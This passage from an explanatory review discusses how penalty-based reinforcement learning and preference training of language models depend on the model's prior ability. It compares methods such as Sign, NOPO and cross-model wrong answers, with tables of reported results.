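Penalties can direct a model towards the right answer only if it already has some chance of reaching it. GRPO has an additional problem with hard questions. If all the attempts in a group fail, each one's score equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tests a method called Sign, which still penalises the attempts in such a group. The table shows Sign's results after 200 steps of training on school word problems.

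| Model | Before | After | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17.4% | No improvement | None |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 75.1% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.4% | 81.7% | 38% |

The paper concludes that stronger models gain less once they pass a minimum level of ability. The stronger of the two successful models in the table did gain fewer percentage points, but both closed nearly the same share of the gap to a perfect score, so it may have gained less only because it had less room to improve. The weakest model's failure is more informative. It almost never solved most of the problems, so pushing it away from its failed attempts was unlikely to lead it to a solution. The comparison covers few models, with only two or three runs of each successful one, and the training also rewarded correct attempts.

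Rewards can fail for weak models too. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a case in which a weak model sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. If the model rarely chooses the correct next step, that step brings no clear advantage, and training can make the bad reasoning more likely. With the same rewards, a better starting model learns the correct steps.

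Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, adjust the penalties to what the model can do. They study tasks in which a check can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program can pass a few tests and still be faulty. When Qwen3-4B wrote programs for one collection of problems, 64.5% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reward many faulty ones.

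Their method, NOPO, penalises failed attempts and never rewards successful ones. It multiplies each penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed the check. If two of eight attempts pass, the penalties are at a quarter of full strength, and if none pass, the model learns nothing from that problem. The penalty on an answer also fades once the answer's probability falls well below its original level, which should limit the squeezing effect.

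| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| Full penalties, weak rewards | 50.7% | 48.8% |
| NOPO | 52.9% | 52.1% |

The figures are averages over five sets of programming, logic and mathematics problems, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is right. This measure favours methods that keep a model's answers varied, so NOPO's lead might be smaller if each model had only one attempt at each problem.

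NOPO ignores groups in which every attempt fails, while Sign penalises them. Their results are compatible because Sign also rewards correct attempts. When an attempt is correct, the reward pushes the model toward that answer, which penalties for wrong answers don't do. Even with its penalties for complete failure, Sign too did not improve a model that almost always failed.

The need for some existing ability is clearer here than in the research on people, where prior knowledge had no consistent effect on how much they gained from studying errors. This need may apply only when training penalizes wrong answers, since even the smallest model that Tian and colleagues tested gained from imitating failed solutions.

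### Are a model's own errors more useful than borrowed ones?

Reinforcement learning usually penalises errors that the model has just made. Preference training can use a fixed set of answers, which may come from other models or from an earlier version of the same one. Using fixed answers takes less computation, because the model doesn't have to write new ones during training. But according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), learning to rank other solutions may not correct an error that the model makes only after a step it takes in its own solutions.

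*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which preference training worked better on a model's current answers than on a fixed set. The squeezing effect offers one reason. A fixed set still includes rejected answers that the model has stopped giving, so training keeps pushing down answers that are already rare. Ren and Sutherland found that if this goes on for too long, even the desired answers become less likely. When the model writes new answers during training, rare ones seldom come up, so training seldom penalizes them.

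However, using a model's own answers does not guarantee success. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers made it refuse less. When Razin and colleagues used answers from various other models, which people had sorted into good and bad, the chosen answers became more likely and refusals did not fall. The answers in those pairs differed clearly, while many of the model's own pairs contained two refusals.

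Wrong answers taken from another model also differ in quality. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) added wrong answers from a larger model to training that already included correct ones. The table shows how much different kinds of wrong answers changed the results compared with adding none.

| Wrong answers added | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
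| Nearly correct | +2.02 points | +3.92 points |
| Clearly invalid | −0.52 points | −4.03 points |

In a separate comparison, adding one wrong answer per question raised average accuracy by 1.40 points, but adding a second lowered it by 0.45.

Nearly correct answers may work better because they resemble mistakes the model could make itself. The model is probably already unlikely to give a clearly invalid answer, so penalising one teaches it little and may make better answers less likely. Di and colleagues apply the same idea by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. They cite Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in which models learned much more from nearly correct answers than from random wrong ones.

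This seems to conflict with the finding that similar pairs are dangerous, but two refusals can differ only in wording, whereas a nearly correct solution differs from a correct one in a step that changes the result. Razin and colleagues also measured similarity by the model's internal representations. The number of differences in wording did not predict which pairs would make the chosen answer less likely, so a developer cannot reliably identify the harmful pairs by reading them.
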